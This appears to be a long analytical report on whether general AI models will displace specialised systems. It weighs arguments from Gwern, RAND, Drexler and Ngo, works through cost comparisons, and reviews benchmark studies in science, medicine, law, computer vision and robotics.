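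This argument favours breadth. More autonomy does not help an agent that can only book flights if it never receives the email about the meeting. But a company could get much of the same benefit by having a general system coordinate its specialised ones. That would spread general AI without displacing the specialised systems.

### Agents and tools

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, is often cited as a reason to expect powerful general AI. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could work as a tool. A tool AI calculates what to do and shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI acts on the answer itself.

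Gwern argues that agents will act more effectively than tools because people slow tools down. Suppose a share-trading program takes five milliseconds to choose a trade and a human supervisor somehow takes another five to approve it. Even an infinitely fast program could only halve the total time. A rival without a supervisor would not have this limit.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing and people chose between their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

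The essay also claims, less obviously, that agents will be better at learning. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn little from another dog, but if it can choose its own data, it can choose more photographs of cats. An agent can similarly decide how long to work on a problem, which experiment to run or when to look something up. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. According to Gwern, playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level.

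Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to act as a tool by only giving advice, so it does equally well when acting doesn't help and better when it does. Gwern states that the proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when it should not act, and enough time to benefit from its early experiments. Otherwise, an agent could do worse than a tool by acting when it should have left the decision to a person.

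These are good arguments for agency, but they give little support for generality. AlphaGo and a trading program both get the advantages Gwern describes, including control over their own learning, but each does only one kind of task. A company persuaded by the essay could replace each of its specialised tools with a specialised agent.

The proof is much less convincing when adapted to argue that a general system is never worse than a specialised one because it can always behave like one. An agent can become a tool by not acting, but a general system cannot become a chess champion just by ignoring everything except chess. It must already play chess that well, and the training and capacity devoted to its other skills may have left it weaker. A developer could include a copy of every specialised system inside the general one, but the general system would then have to choose the right copy for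 each job, and routers often choose the wrong one.

Gwern also concedes that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Gwern still predicts constant economic pressure to adopt them, and expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse.

### RAND's estimate of the rewards

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report published by the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tries to estimate this pressure by comparing two imaginary futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, narrow AI systems help people to work but never replace them. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, without supervision, and can copy itself.

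In Agent World, the economy's output is

Y = K^α × [A(L + ωM)]^(1 − α).

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and M is the number of AI workers. Each AI worker does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, measures how much output depends on capital. The equation for Tool World is the same but omits the term ωM. If an economy had as many AI workers as human workers, and each AI worker did the work of two people, its effective workforce would triple. With capital and technology unchanged, output would roughly double.

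AI also speeds up research, which raises A. In Tool World, it makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI systems do research themselves, and their number can grow far faster than the human population.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Average growth was 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was lower, at 2.6 points, because a minority of runs with explosive growth pulled up the average. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World did better in about 2% of the runs, when AI workers were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

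The assumptions favour Agent World: developers have worked out how to make AI safe, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, and the transition causes no unemployment or political backlash. Sytsma acknowledges that faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising, since the model ties growth in Tool World to the human population. Even so, by the report's calculation, safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much one dislikes risk, would justify staying with tools until 2045.

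The main difficulty in applying the model to displacement is that its two worlds differ in two ways at once. Tool World's AI is narrow and assists people, while Agent World's is general and works alone. The model leaves out general systems that only assist people, such as a chatbot that drafts letters for a lawyer to check, and specialised systems that work alone, such as a trading program.

Agency appears to account for most of the difference, because nothing in the equation measures breadth. M could stand for a billion copies of one general system or for a billion specialised agents that together cover every job, and output would be the same. Generality would matter if it were the only affordable way to cover every job, which depends on the cost of building each specialised system and the shortage of data for some tasks. Sytsma's figures show how large the rewards for replacing human labour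 might be, but they give a company no reason to prefer one general agent to several specialised ones.

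## Why specialised systems could survive

A large enough collection of specialised systems could, in principle, do everything a general system can. Whether they would survive in practice depends on how well they work together, how well they perform and what they cost to run.

### General ability as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how such a collection might work, using a model called "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task an AI system performs for someone, such as translating a document or recognising an image. Some services coordinate other services, and some develop new ones. If a customer needs something no existing service provides, the development services work out what the customer wants, suggest a design, then build the new service, test it and monitor it in use.

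The whole collection of services then has general ability, so no single agent needs it. The collection grows as developers add services. Drexler says the "comprehensive" in the model's name means practically the same as the "general" in AGI. Anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide something the services couldn't has therefore either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible.

In this model, development services can build systems for new tasks, which are the main weakness of a fixed set of specialised systems. If the rules of chess changed, the old chess service would be useless, but the development services could build another. How long the user had to wait for it would depend on how much of AI research was automated by then. Drexler expects that share to rise gradually, because AI can take over research tasks from people one by one.

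A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. Translating well might require a deep understanding of history, chemistry and psychology, but a translation service would use this knowledge only to turn one text into another. It would not need the ability to develop other AI systems, because separate development services would do that.

Critics object that building many separate systems would be expensive. Drexler responds that developers already make broad systems by combining narrower components. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, has separate components for vision, planning and speech. Automated development would also make each specialised system cheaper, but it would make general systems cheaper too. If automation cut every cost in the earlier formula by 90%, the general route would still pay for itself at the same number of tasks. Specialised systems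 gain only if their development costs fall faster than those of general systems.

Drexler wrote the report before large language models were widely used, and argued that giving one agent every ability would add needless complexity. In 2023, he accepted that language models had significantly weakened this argument, though not decisively. By then, a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

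### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that powerful services in Drexler's model are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. The second problem matters more for displacement, because customers could leave services that worked poorly together.

Ngo worries that combining services for an unfamiliar task requires a broad understanding of the world. If a hurricane hits a company's factory, for example, someone has to work out how the damage affects suppliers, staff, customers and insurance. A system that could coordinate all of this might closely resemble the general agent it was supposed to replace.

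Drexler's defenders reply that services can have broad understanding, as the translation example shows, and that the coordinator could consist of smaller services with limited jobs. The two sides then disagree about how much performance a company would lose by dividing the work this way, and neither offers a measurement.

Ngo and Drexler's defenders also disagree about which precedents are relevant. Ngo points out that the only known example of general intelligence is humans, who are individuals pursuing open-ended goals. Drexler's defenders think the history of technology is a better guide, because AI comes from research and development, not evolution. Ngo answers that no earlier technology could do every human task, whether as one agent or as a distributed system. Both precedents are weak evidence, because human intelligence was not engineered and no earlier technology is comparable to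 general AI.

Ngo accepts that services may describe the early stages of advanced AI well, but expects unified agents to overtake them eventually, because such agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder to improve themselves. Drexler's defenders question whether agents would improve faster, and add that, given enough time, people could use the services to build systems that keep new agents under control, much as governments control most people today. Ngo doubts that countries would coordinate well enough to do this.

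Drexler also expects people to build AGI agents unless someone prevents it, and concedes that advanced services would make this easier. He claims, however, that these agents would add little value to what the services already offered. If Ngo is right about the agents' efficiency, specialised systems might survive only for a while.

### Whether a modular planner is one general system

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes a chief executive's planner that combines four AIs, a small version of Drexler's model. Carlsmith notes that engineers would have designed the components to plan together, so the system's ability to plan would not be an accident.

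The combined planner is an agent but not a general system, because it does only one kind of work and could not, for instance, read an X-ray. If engineers kept adding components until it could do almost anything, it would behave like a general system, and a user might not know or care how many AIs had worked on an answer.

Whether to count such a collection as one system depends on the question being asked. Someone worried about what AI might do to the world can sensibly treat it as one system, because its combined plans are what affect people. For someone asking whether specialised AI survives, it matters more whether a company can replace the components separately. If the company can swap in a better earnings predictor from another developer, specialised earnings predictors still have a market. If the four components only work as a set, the planner is a single product with internal divisions,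 like a language model that sends each query to a subset of its own parameters.

### The advantages of concentrating on one task

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems will win because resources are limited. A developer that devotes all its resources to one task should do better at it than one that divides the same resources among many. Finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem.

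The theorem gives this argument only limited support. It covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people pay for are finite and often overlap. For example, translating a contract and summarising it both require understanding the contract.

The argument about budgets is more practical, but it assumes that the budgets are equal. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a prize competition on the future of AI, predicts that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform one general system if both had the same data and computing power. In practice, the developer of a general system may have far more of both. Suppose a specialist developer spends $10 million on one task, while a general developer spends $1 billion on 50 tasks. Even if nothing learned on one task helps with another, the general developer has spent $20 million on each, and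 the specialist would have to use its money at least twice as well to match it.

A specialised system can outperform a general one because its developer can choose the design, data and tests to suit a single task. AlphaFold is the main example. Its developers designed and trained it specifically to predict protein structures, and it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues think that an AI expected to fold both proteins and laundry would not match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it had a specialised part for the job. A general system with such a part could still displace the separate specialist.

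AlphaFold is also a favourable case for specialisation. Scientists can compare a predicted protein structure with the real one, and they had already worked out many structures by experiment. Running a company offers no such clear answers and far less data. Specialised systems are therefore likely to last longest at tasks that, like AlphaFold's, have clear answers and plenty of data.

More computing power might erode specialised systems' lead. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but argue that it concerns how much developers need to know about proteins. A system could learn almost everything for itself and still benefit from learning only about proteins. The experiments on transfer suggest that whether it would benefit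 depends on the task.

Better data could help specialised systems in fields with fewer clear answers. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes training many small language models, each on carefully chosen material from one field. Developers would first turn this material into a knowledge graph, which records facts as links between things, such as a drug and the protein it blocks. They would then follow chains of links to generate practice questions that take several steps to answer. One project produced more than 24,000 medical reasoning tasks this way, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on them outperformed larger general models on a medical test.

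Hospitals and companies also hold valuable documents that they have never published. A specialist developer with access to them has data that the developers of general models lack. This advantage is smaller if the hospital or company can let a general model look up the same documents when needed.

### Specialists made from general models

A common reply to the case for specialisation is that successful specialised systems increasingly start out as general models. The medical model is an example, as its developers fine-tuned an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. Belova and colleagues recommend this approach because it is cheaper, and suggest starting from models such as Microsoft's Phi or Meta's Llama. Drexler similarly concluded in his 2023 reassessment that general abilities make it easier to build systems for specialised roles.

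If adapting general models becomes the normal way to build specialised systems, general AI will have displaced the old method of building them but not the systems themselves. Developers could adapt each new general model, so specialised systems would improve whenever general models did.

A specialised system stays ahead of general models only while adaptation adds something useful. If a general model already processes 99.9% of invoices correctly, a company has little reason to pay for a specialised version. The developer of a specialised system also needs permission to adapt the best general model. If the model's owner refuses, the developer has to start from a weaker one, and the result may still be worse than the best general model.

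### Running costs

A specialised system that performs no better than a general one can still survive if it is cheaper to run. In the earlier cost example, building a specialised system cost $20 million more than adapting a general one. If the specialised system saves one cent a query, it pays for itself after

$20,000,000 / $0.01 = 2 billion queries.

A company that handles 10 million queries a day would break even in 200 days, but one that handles 10,000 a day would need almost 550 years. Starting from an existing model shortens this time considerably. If the specialised system cost only $200,000 more, it would pay for itself after 20 million queries, which would take the smaller company about five and a half years.

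The saving may not last that long. Suppose a query costs 1.5 cents on the general system and 0.5 cents on the specialised one. If only the general system's cost halves, the saving falls from one cent to a quarter of a cent per query. The original $20 million would then take 8 billion queries to recover.

Belova and colleagues cite an estimate that running models, rather than training them, accounts for 80% to 90% of AI computing. They expect small specialised models to reduce this burden. A model with 8 billion parameters can answer a short question on a laptop in about 0.4 seconds, using roughly 3 joules of energy. By one estimate, a long query to DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, uses 29 watt-hours, or about 104,000 joules. Belova and colleagues acknowledge that the queries differ too much in length for a fair comparison.

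Their figures also show that energy use and price can be lower without specialisation. The energy estimate for DeepSeek-R1 falls from 29 watt-hours to about 7 when the model runs on Microsoft's cloud service. Among general models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, while DeepSeek-R1 cost about $2.19 at its launch. A specialist's toughest competitor on price may therefore be a small general model. Specialisation saves money only if it allows a smaller or simpler model to do the task well enough.

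Small models can also run without an internet connection. A technician in an underground factory could use one to diagnose a faulty machine without access to a large general model in a data centre.

Belova and colleagues propose choosing the model M* with the best performance per unit of energy and cost:

M* = arg max P(M) / [E(M) + λC(M)].

P(M) is the model's performance in the relevant field, E(M) is the energy it uses over its lifetime and C(M) is its economic cost. The weight λ reflects the constraints on using the model. The table applies the formula to three imaginary systems.

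| System | Performance | Energy plus weighted cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General system | 96 | 12 | 8 |
| Specialised system | 90 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Simple keyword program | 20 | 0.1 | 200 |

The formula ranks the keyword program first, even though the program gets four out of five answers wrong. Belova and colleagues say they want expert-level performance on a tight budget, so a buyer should first rule out every system below that level. If the minimum score were 85, the specialised system would rank first by a wide margin.

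The cheaper specialised system could still be the wrong choice where errors are expensive. It makes six more errors per 100 queries than the general system. If each error costs $10, those extra errors add an average of 60 cents to every query, far more than the one cent saved. Low running costs therefore help specialised systems most when they are about as accurate as general ones, or when errors cost little.

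### A market of AI agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialised agents could survive competition with a general one in an artificial market. All the agents ran on the same language model with fixed parameters. They differed in their prompts, which told them when to act and what to do, and in some experiments also in their tools.

At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions for acting were met bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acted. It paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, and the last agent to act collected any reward for completing the task. Suppose three agents act in turn, bidding 3, 5 and 8, and the reward is 10. The first pays 3 to the house and receives 5, the second pays 5 and receives 8, and the third pays 8 and receives 10. All three profit, including the two that did only preparatory work.

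Agents also paid rent periodically, and the market removed those that ran out of money. New agents had prompts based on those of rich agents or on corrected versions of failed ones. A new agent's bid was slightly higher than its competitors' bids, so it was sure to win its first auction and be tested.

In one experiment, Qi and colleagues used questions about company finances, which required four tools for tasks such as searching official filings and the web. Each specialised agent had one tool. The researchers then added a generalist with all four. The generalist multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th of 30 training tasks, but soon fell back to a single agent and stayed there. The specialists in filings and web searches kept multiplying, to roughly five to eight agents late in training.

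Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the prompts developed. The filings specialist learned to check for particular mistakes, such as using the wrong company or financial year. The generalist collected broad advice about dividing up questions, comparing sources and checking whether figures seemed plausible. This advice made it more careful in general, but less competitive at any one step.

The generalist did not disappear, however, and the specialists' performance advantage is uncertain. In the main finance experiment, a market of specialists answered 60% of the 20 test questions correctly, compared with 45% for a single agent with every tool, a difference of only three answers. In mathematics, the market's best run scored 57.0%, against 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent, but the market averaged only 43.9%.

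The experiment resembles a real market in that useful agents prospered, useless ones went bankrupt and nobody planned the division of labour. But agents won work by paying the most for it, whereas real customers compare quality and price. The agents also had no development costs to recover. Qi and colleagues prove that bids should eventually reflect the value of the best available agent, but they assume that similar situations keep recurring and that good new agents keep appearing. Thirty tasks may be too few to meet those conditions.

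The most important difference is that every specialist was the same general language model with a narrow prompt and a single tool. None had the special design or training that made AlphaFold successful. The experiment suggests that dividing work into narrow roles can be useful, but it can't show whether separately built specialised systems would survive.

### General systems that use specialised tools

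General and specialised systems can also survive together, with the general system calling the specialised ones as tools. Belova and colleagues give the example of a language model that calls AlphaFold when it needs a protein structure, because language models are bad at predicting these. Similarly, the language model could use a dedicated statistical model to forecast share prices.

Belova and colleagues propose using a coordinating model to organise whole collections of specialists. If a storm disrupts a company's deliveries, the coordinator could query a weather model about the storm, a logistics model about which shipments it will delay and a legal model about who is liable, then combine their answers. It would need to identify which questions depend on others, handle disagreements between specialists and check the final result. Belova and colleagues list the difficulty of integration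 and coordination as the main risk of their approach, and the poor performance of many routers suggests that this concern is justified.

This arrangement makes the word "displace" ambiguous. Imagine a biologist who used to open AlphaFold directly but now asks a chatbot, which runs AlphaFold in the background. The chatbot has replaced AlphaFold as the program the biologist opens, but AlphaFold still makes the prediction, and people may use it more than before because it has become easier to use. A better test of displacement is to remove the specialised system. If the results get worse, the general system still depends on it.

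A specialised system could remain essential while its developer lost influence and direct contact with customers. Whoever controls the chatbot can decide which protein program it calls, demand a lower price or replace the program with their own.

People may be easier to displace in this arrangement than specialised software. At the insurance company in the earlier example, a general system that took over combining the results would displace a claims handler, while the three specialised systems would stay in use.

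## Tests of general models against specialised systems and people

By late 2026, researchers had compared general models directly with specialised systems in science, medicine, law and computer vision. Some results favoured general models and others favoured specialised systems. The results need careful reading because many of the testers had a stake in the outcome and the competing systems often had different information.

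### Laboratory science

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science. A typical question shows a spectrum, a microscope image or a table of measurements and asks what conclusion the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%.

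The gap is large, but the two groups differ in more than specialisation. The general group includes the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All four science models belong to one family, Intern, because few science models can handle images well enough to take the test. One of the four scored 29.0%, higher than several of the general models. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from those of size and training. They are affiliated with Alibaba, which makes some of the general models, though Google and OpenAI models took the top three places.

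The test is therefore good evidence that scientists should choose a leading general model over an Intern model for help reading laboratory results, but it does little to show that training a model for science makes it worse at science.

The 28 models averaged 38.6% on questions within one discipline and 32.0% on questions that crossed disciplines, where breadth ought to help most. The cross-disciplinary questions may simply be harder, but general training has evidently not made it easy to combine fields.

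### Clinical questions

Han and colleagues point to a similar result in medicine. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools designed to answer doctors' questions. The table shows the scores that Dennstädt reported in *Medicine*.

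| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (% correct) | 97.4 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| 500 tasks from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with marking criteria (out of 100) | 79.3 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| 100 real queries from doctors (scale of 1 to 4) | 3.62 | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

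For the real queries, 12 doctors marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the general models did better on average and on most individual queries. The AI summary in an ordinary Google search scored 3.27, about the same as the two clinical tools.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the bitter argument that the study started. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably been trained on the exam and HealthBench answers, so the researchers added the real queries. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product and had published the paper after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the study and says that the team disclosed its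 relevant interests. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, says that general models are more fluent and conversational, which may have led the doctors to rate them more highly.

Within weeks, a second study reached the opposite conclusion. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. For questions in their own specialties, 149 doctors compared pairs of anonymous answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The general models could search the web.

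Feng and colleagues scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's lead was largest on source quality, at +38.8.

OpenEvidence collected the data and ran the survey, but Feng and colleagues do not work for the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% of them completed the survey. Just over half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin.

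The studies may disagree partly because each took its real queries from users of one side's product. General models won in the first, which used queries that doctors had typed into their hospital's own version of GPT, while OpenEvidence won in the second, which used queries from its own users. Doctors may well take different problems to each product. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a tricky case to a general model.

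The choice of queries cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both studies also used HealthBench and still disagreed. In the first study, where a panel of AI models marked the answers, OpenEvidence finished far behind. In the second, where specialists compared answers side by side, it led on accuracy by 14.1 points. The studies tested different versions of some models, but the marking method may also have affected which system ranked higher. Neither study measured patient outcomes.

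In other medical tests, how well specialised models compared depended on which general model they were up against. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of 38 models, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above the best medical model. Google's MedGemma 27B, a fairly small medical model, scored 5.9%, about the same as the general Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, although MedGemma 27B often came second.

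*Medmarks* (2026) instead compares medical models with the general models they were built from, and finds that medical training improved scores on most of the datasets. These findings are compatible, because medical training can improve a model and still leave it scoring below a much larger general model. The comparison with the original model is more useful to a developer deciding whether to fine-tune, while a hospital choosing between finished products needs a comparison with the best general model.

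*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, by MedGemma's developers, reports that the model beat much larger general models on tasks involving medical images. Its smallest version needed only about one five-hundredth of the computation of the most expensive rival.

### Small models that match the leaders

Some developers report that small specialised models can match the best general ones. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 330 multiple-choice problems based on current research into materials, some of it unpublished. Many describe an experiment, and the model has to predict what the researchers found. Experts in each field checked the problems.

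The best general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.7%. Further training on materials science raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, from 36.7% to 55.4%.

The adapted model leads by 1.7 points, or fewer than six of the 330 problems, and its score lies well inside GPT-6 Astra's 95% confidence interval of 48.9% to 58.4%, so the result is best read as a tie. Even a tie is impressive for such a small model, but the team that wrote the test also trained the model and used the test to guide the training. The model could therefore have learned patterns specific to this test. However, it also improved on public tests of materials science, and its average score on general tests did not fall.

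Stephen and Jha (2026) report a clearer win in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*. They used the knowledge-graph method that Belova and colleagues recommend and took all the facts from one neuroscience textbook. One chain of facts runs from the brain region that produces dopamine, through the area that dopamine inhibits, to the part that controls movement.

Stephen and Jha trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions that require one or two links of such a chain, then tested it on questions that require three to five. It answered 89.5% correctly, up from 78.1% before training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, answered 84.8% correctly. The smaller model's lead grew with the length of the chain, from 3.8 points at three links to 5.8 at five, which suggests that it had learned to combine facts, since its training included no chains that long.

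However, the test strongly favours the small model. The questions come from the same graph as its training material, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that graph. Gemini had no special preparation. Stephen and Jha acknowledge this imbalance and expect that a leading model would also do better after similar training.

By this report's definitions, a version of Gemini trained only to do neuroscience would be a specialised system, so it is reasonable to leave the general model unadapted when comparing the two kinds of product. But users can give general models documents and tools without retraining them. The FrontierMat team did not allow this, and Stephen and Jha did not compare their model with a Gemini that was given the textbook. Doing so might have reversed the result in either study.

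### Legal questions

In law, the information available to each system seems to have mattered more than its training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters developed from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. The company calls Thomson a general-purpose model but gave it extra training for legal, tax and news work.

The company asked 35 attorney editors to write queries like those they would use at work and then choose between two anonymous answers. One answer came from Thomson and the other from one of five general models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Over 2,009 legal queries, the editors preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the general model, and preferred the general model in 26% to 33%, with the rest tied.

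The editors also rated each answer separately. Thomson scored 5.1 to 9.5 points higher than its rivals for completeness and 5.7 to 9.1 points higher for usefulness. Its scores for legal soundness were close to theirs, ranging from 1.2 points lower to 2.4 points higher.

Thomson could also search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals could search only the web. When the researchers removed Thomson's legal tools, the editors preferred the full version for 57% of legal queries and the reduced version for 24%.

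The results were much closer in the company's benchmark tests, in which every model had the same tools. Thomson averaged 78.4% on legal tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 78.3%. The model that Thomson started from averaged 73.3%. This suggests that extra training brought an open model level with the best general ones, and that the databases then put it ahead. If so, a law firm might get much the same benefit from a general model with access to the same databases. The firm could buy that combination only if the owner of the databases, which also sells the specialised system, allowed it.

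Thomson did worse outside its speciality. On 1,026 general queries, the editors preferred it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by only 43% to 40% and rated its answers 9.3 points less useful.

### Computer vision

Materials science, neuroscience and law each provide one or two results, but one study of computer vision covers enough tasks to show where general models lead and where they trail within that field. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general models on 34 visual abilities, using 55 benchmarks. None of the researchers work for the companies that made the six models.

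The table compares GPT-6 Astra with specialised systems on 12 of these abilities. Each row has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Detecting objects in three dimensions | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Locating structures in 3D medical scans | 73.9 | 59.4 |
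| Locating the joints of people's bodies | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Locating findings in chest X-rays | 61.5 | 81.8 |
| Restoring degraded images | 17.7 | 30.7 |
| Identifying cell types in tissue samples | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Estimating depth (error, so lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing a scene in 3D (error, so lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 |

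GPT-6 Astra is ahead on the first four tasks and behind on the other eight. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that general models are now strong at interpreting a scene and reasoning about its objects. These models are weaker when the output must be geometrically exact, faithful to the original image or consistent between video frames, and when the task requires rare expert knowledge.

General models can change details when they restore images. Rasheed and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, working with an OpenAI image generator, to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked convincing, but it showed five bowling pins instead of four and changed the writing on a banner. A specialised program kept to the original. Such changes might not matter in a holiday photograph, but an extra shadow on a medical scan could mislead a doctor.

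In the same study, GPT-6 Astra did very well on general questions about medical images, scoring 86.0%, but it was 20 points behind a specialised system at marking where a finding appears on a chest X-ray. A hospital that replaced its X-ray software with GPT-6 Astra could therefore get better answers to questions about an image but less accurate locations for the findings.

Where the study's researchers had no specialised system to compare with, they sometimes used an older general model. For example, the reference score for medical questions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Astra's lead there shows only that general models have improved. The table leaves out such cases. Some of the specialised systems are also old. The one that GPT-6 Astra beat on 3D medical scans dates from 2024, and a newer one might have done better.

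The six general models also differed widely from one another. At detecting objects, GPT-6 Astra and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max beat the specialised system, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored only 31.1. A customer could therefore choose a leading general model and get a much worse result than the specialised system would give. At outlining objects in video, GPT-6 Astra scored 84.5 and the next-best general model 57.9. A buyer who had seen only the other five models would have thought specialised systems had a safe lead in video, so such a lead could shrink quickly.

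GPT-6 Astra matched specialised models at detecting objects in three dimensions when it was allowed to reason for longer. But this could raise the cost of a task by up to 13 times, sometimes for little improvement. For satellite images, Rasheed and colleagues found it more effective to let the general model call a specialised one.

### Robots

The evidence on robots is more limited. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, has built a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot to perform ten household and industrial tasks.

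A general model's score on such a test is weak evidence of whether it would displace specialised controllers unless a controller built for the same tasks has been given the same test. If the general model succeeded in 70% of its attempts, a factory would have no reason to replace a specialised controller that succeeded in 95%, but the general model would be a better choice than one that succeeded in only 40%.

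Research by Anthropic suggests that general models may still need specialised ones to move a robot's body. General models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and object-handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Anthropic concluded that the leading models of the time could not control a humanoid robot without such a controller.

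The test proposed earlier was to remove the specialised system and see whether the results get worse. By that test, these general models had not displaced specialised controllers. They had, however, taken over deciding what the robot should do. Rasheed and colleagues found general models strong at a related task, answering questions about scenes that a robot might face. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.3%, and Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model Google developed for robotics, scored 78.5%.

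### Comparisons with people

General models now beat people at some tasks that most people find hard, but do worse than people at some easy ones. In the vision study, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5% on mathematics problems with diagrams, compared with 78.7% for people. It scored 82.7% on counting the objects in a picture, compared with 94.0% for people.

General models can also do well on unfamiliar tasks, for which no specialised system exists. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games without instructions, so a player has to explore each one to discover its rules and goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is some of the best evidence for the advantage a general system should have when its work keeps changing. But the games are small and self-contained, and learning one is much easier than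 learning a new job.

People still outperform both kinds of AI at some expert tasks. In the vision study, people scored 82.0 at identifying cell types in tissue samples, while the specialised system scored 57.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 23.8. A pathology department that compared only the two AI systems might therefore overlook its best option, leaving the work to its staff.

### The pattern by type of task

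General models do best at interpreting evidence, reasoning from it and solving well-defined problems. Specialised systems do best when the output must be an exact measurement, when the images are of a kind few people can read, or when the work depends on data their developers control. People still do better than either at some tasks, such as identifying cell types.

These results differ somewhat from the example of AlphaFold, which suggested that specialised systems would last longest at tasks with clear answers and plenty of data. Two general models have overtaken the specialised system at detecting objects in photographs, a task that fits that description well. The specialised system is still ahead at estimating depth, which also has clear answers. Whether specialised systems stay ahead may depend more on how exact the answer has to be than on whether anyone can check it.

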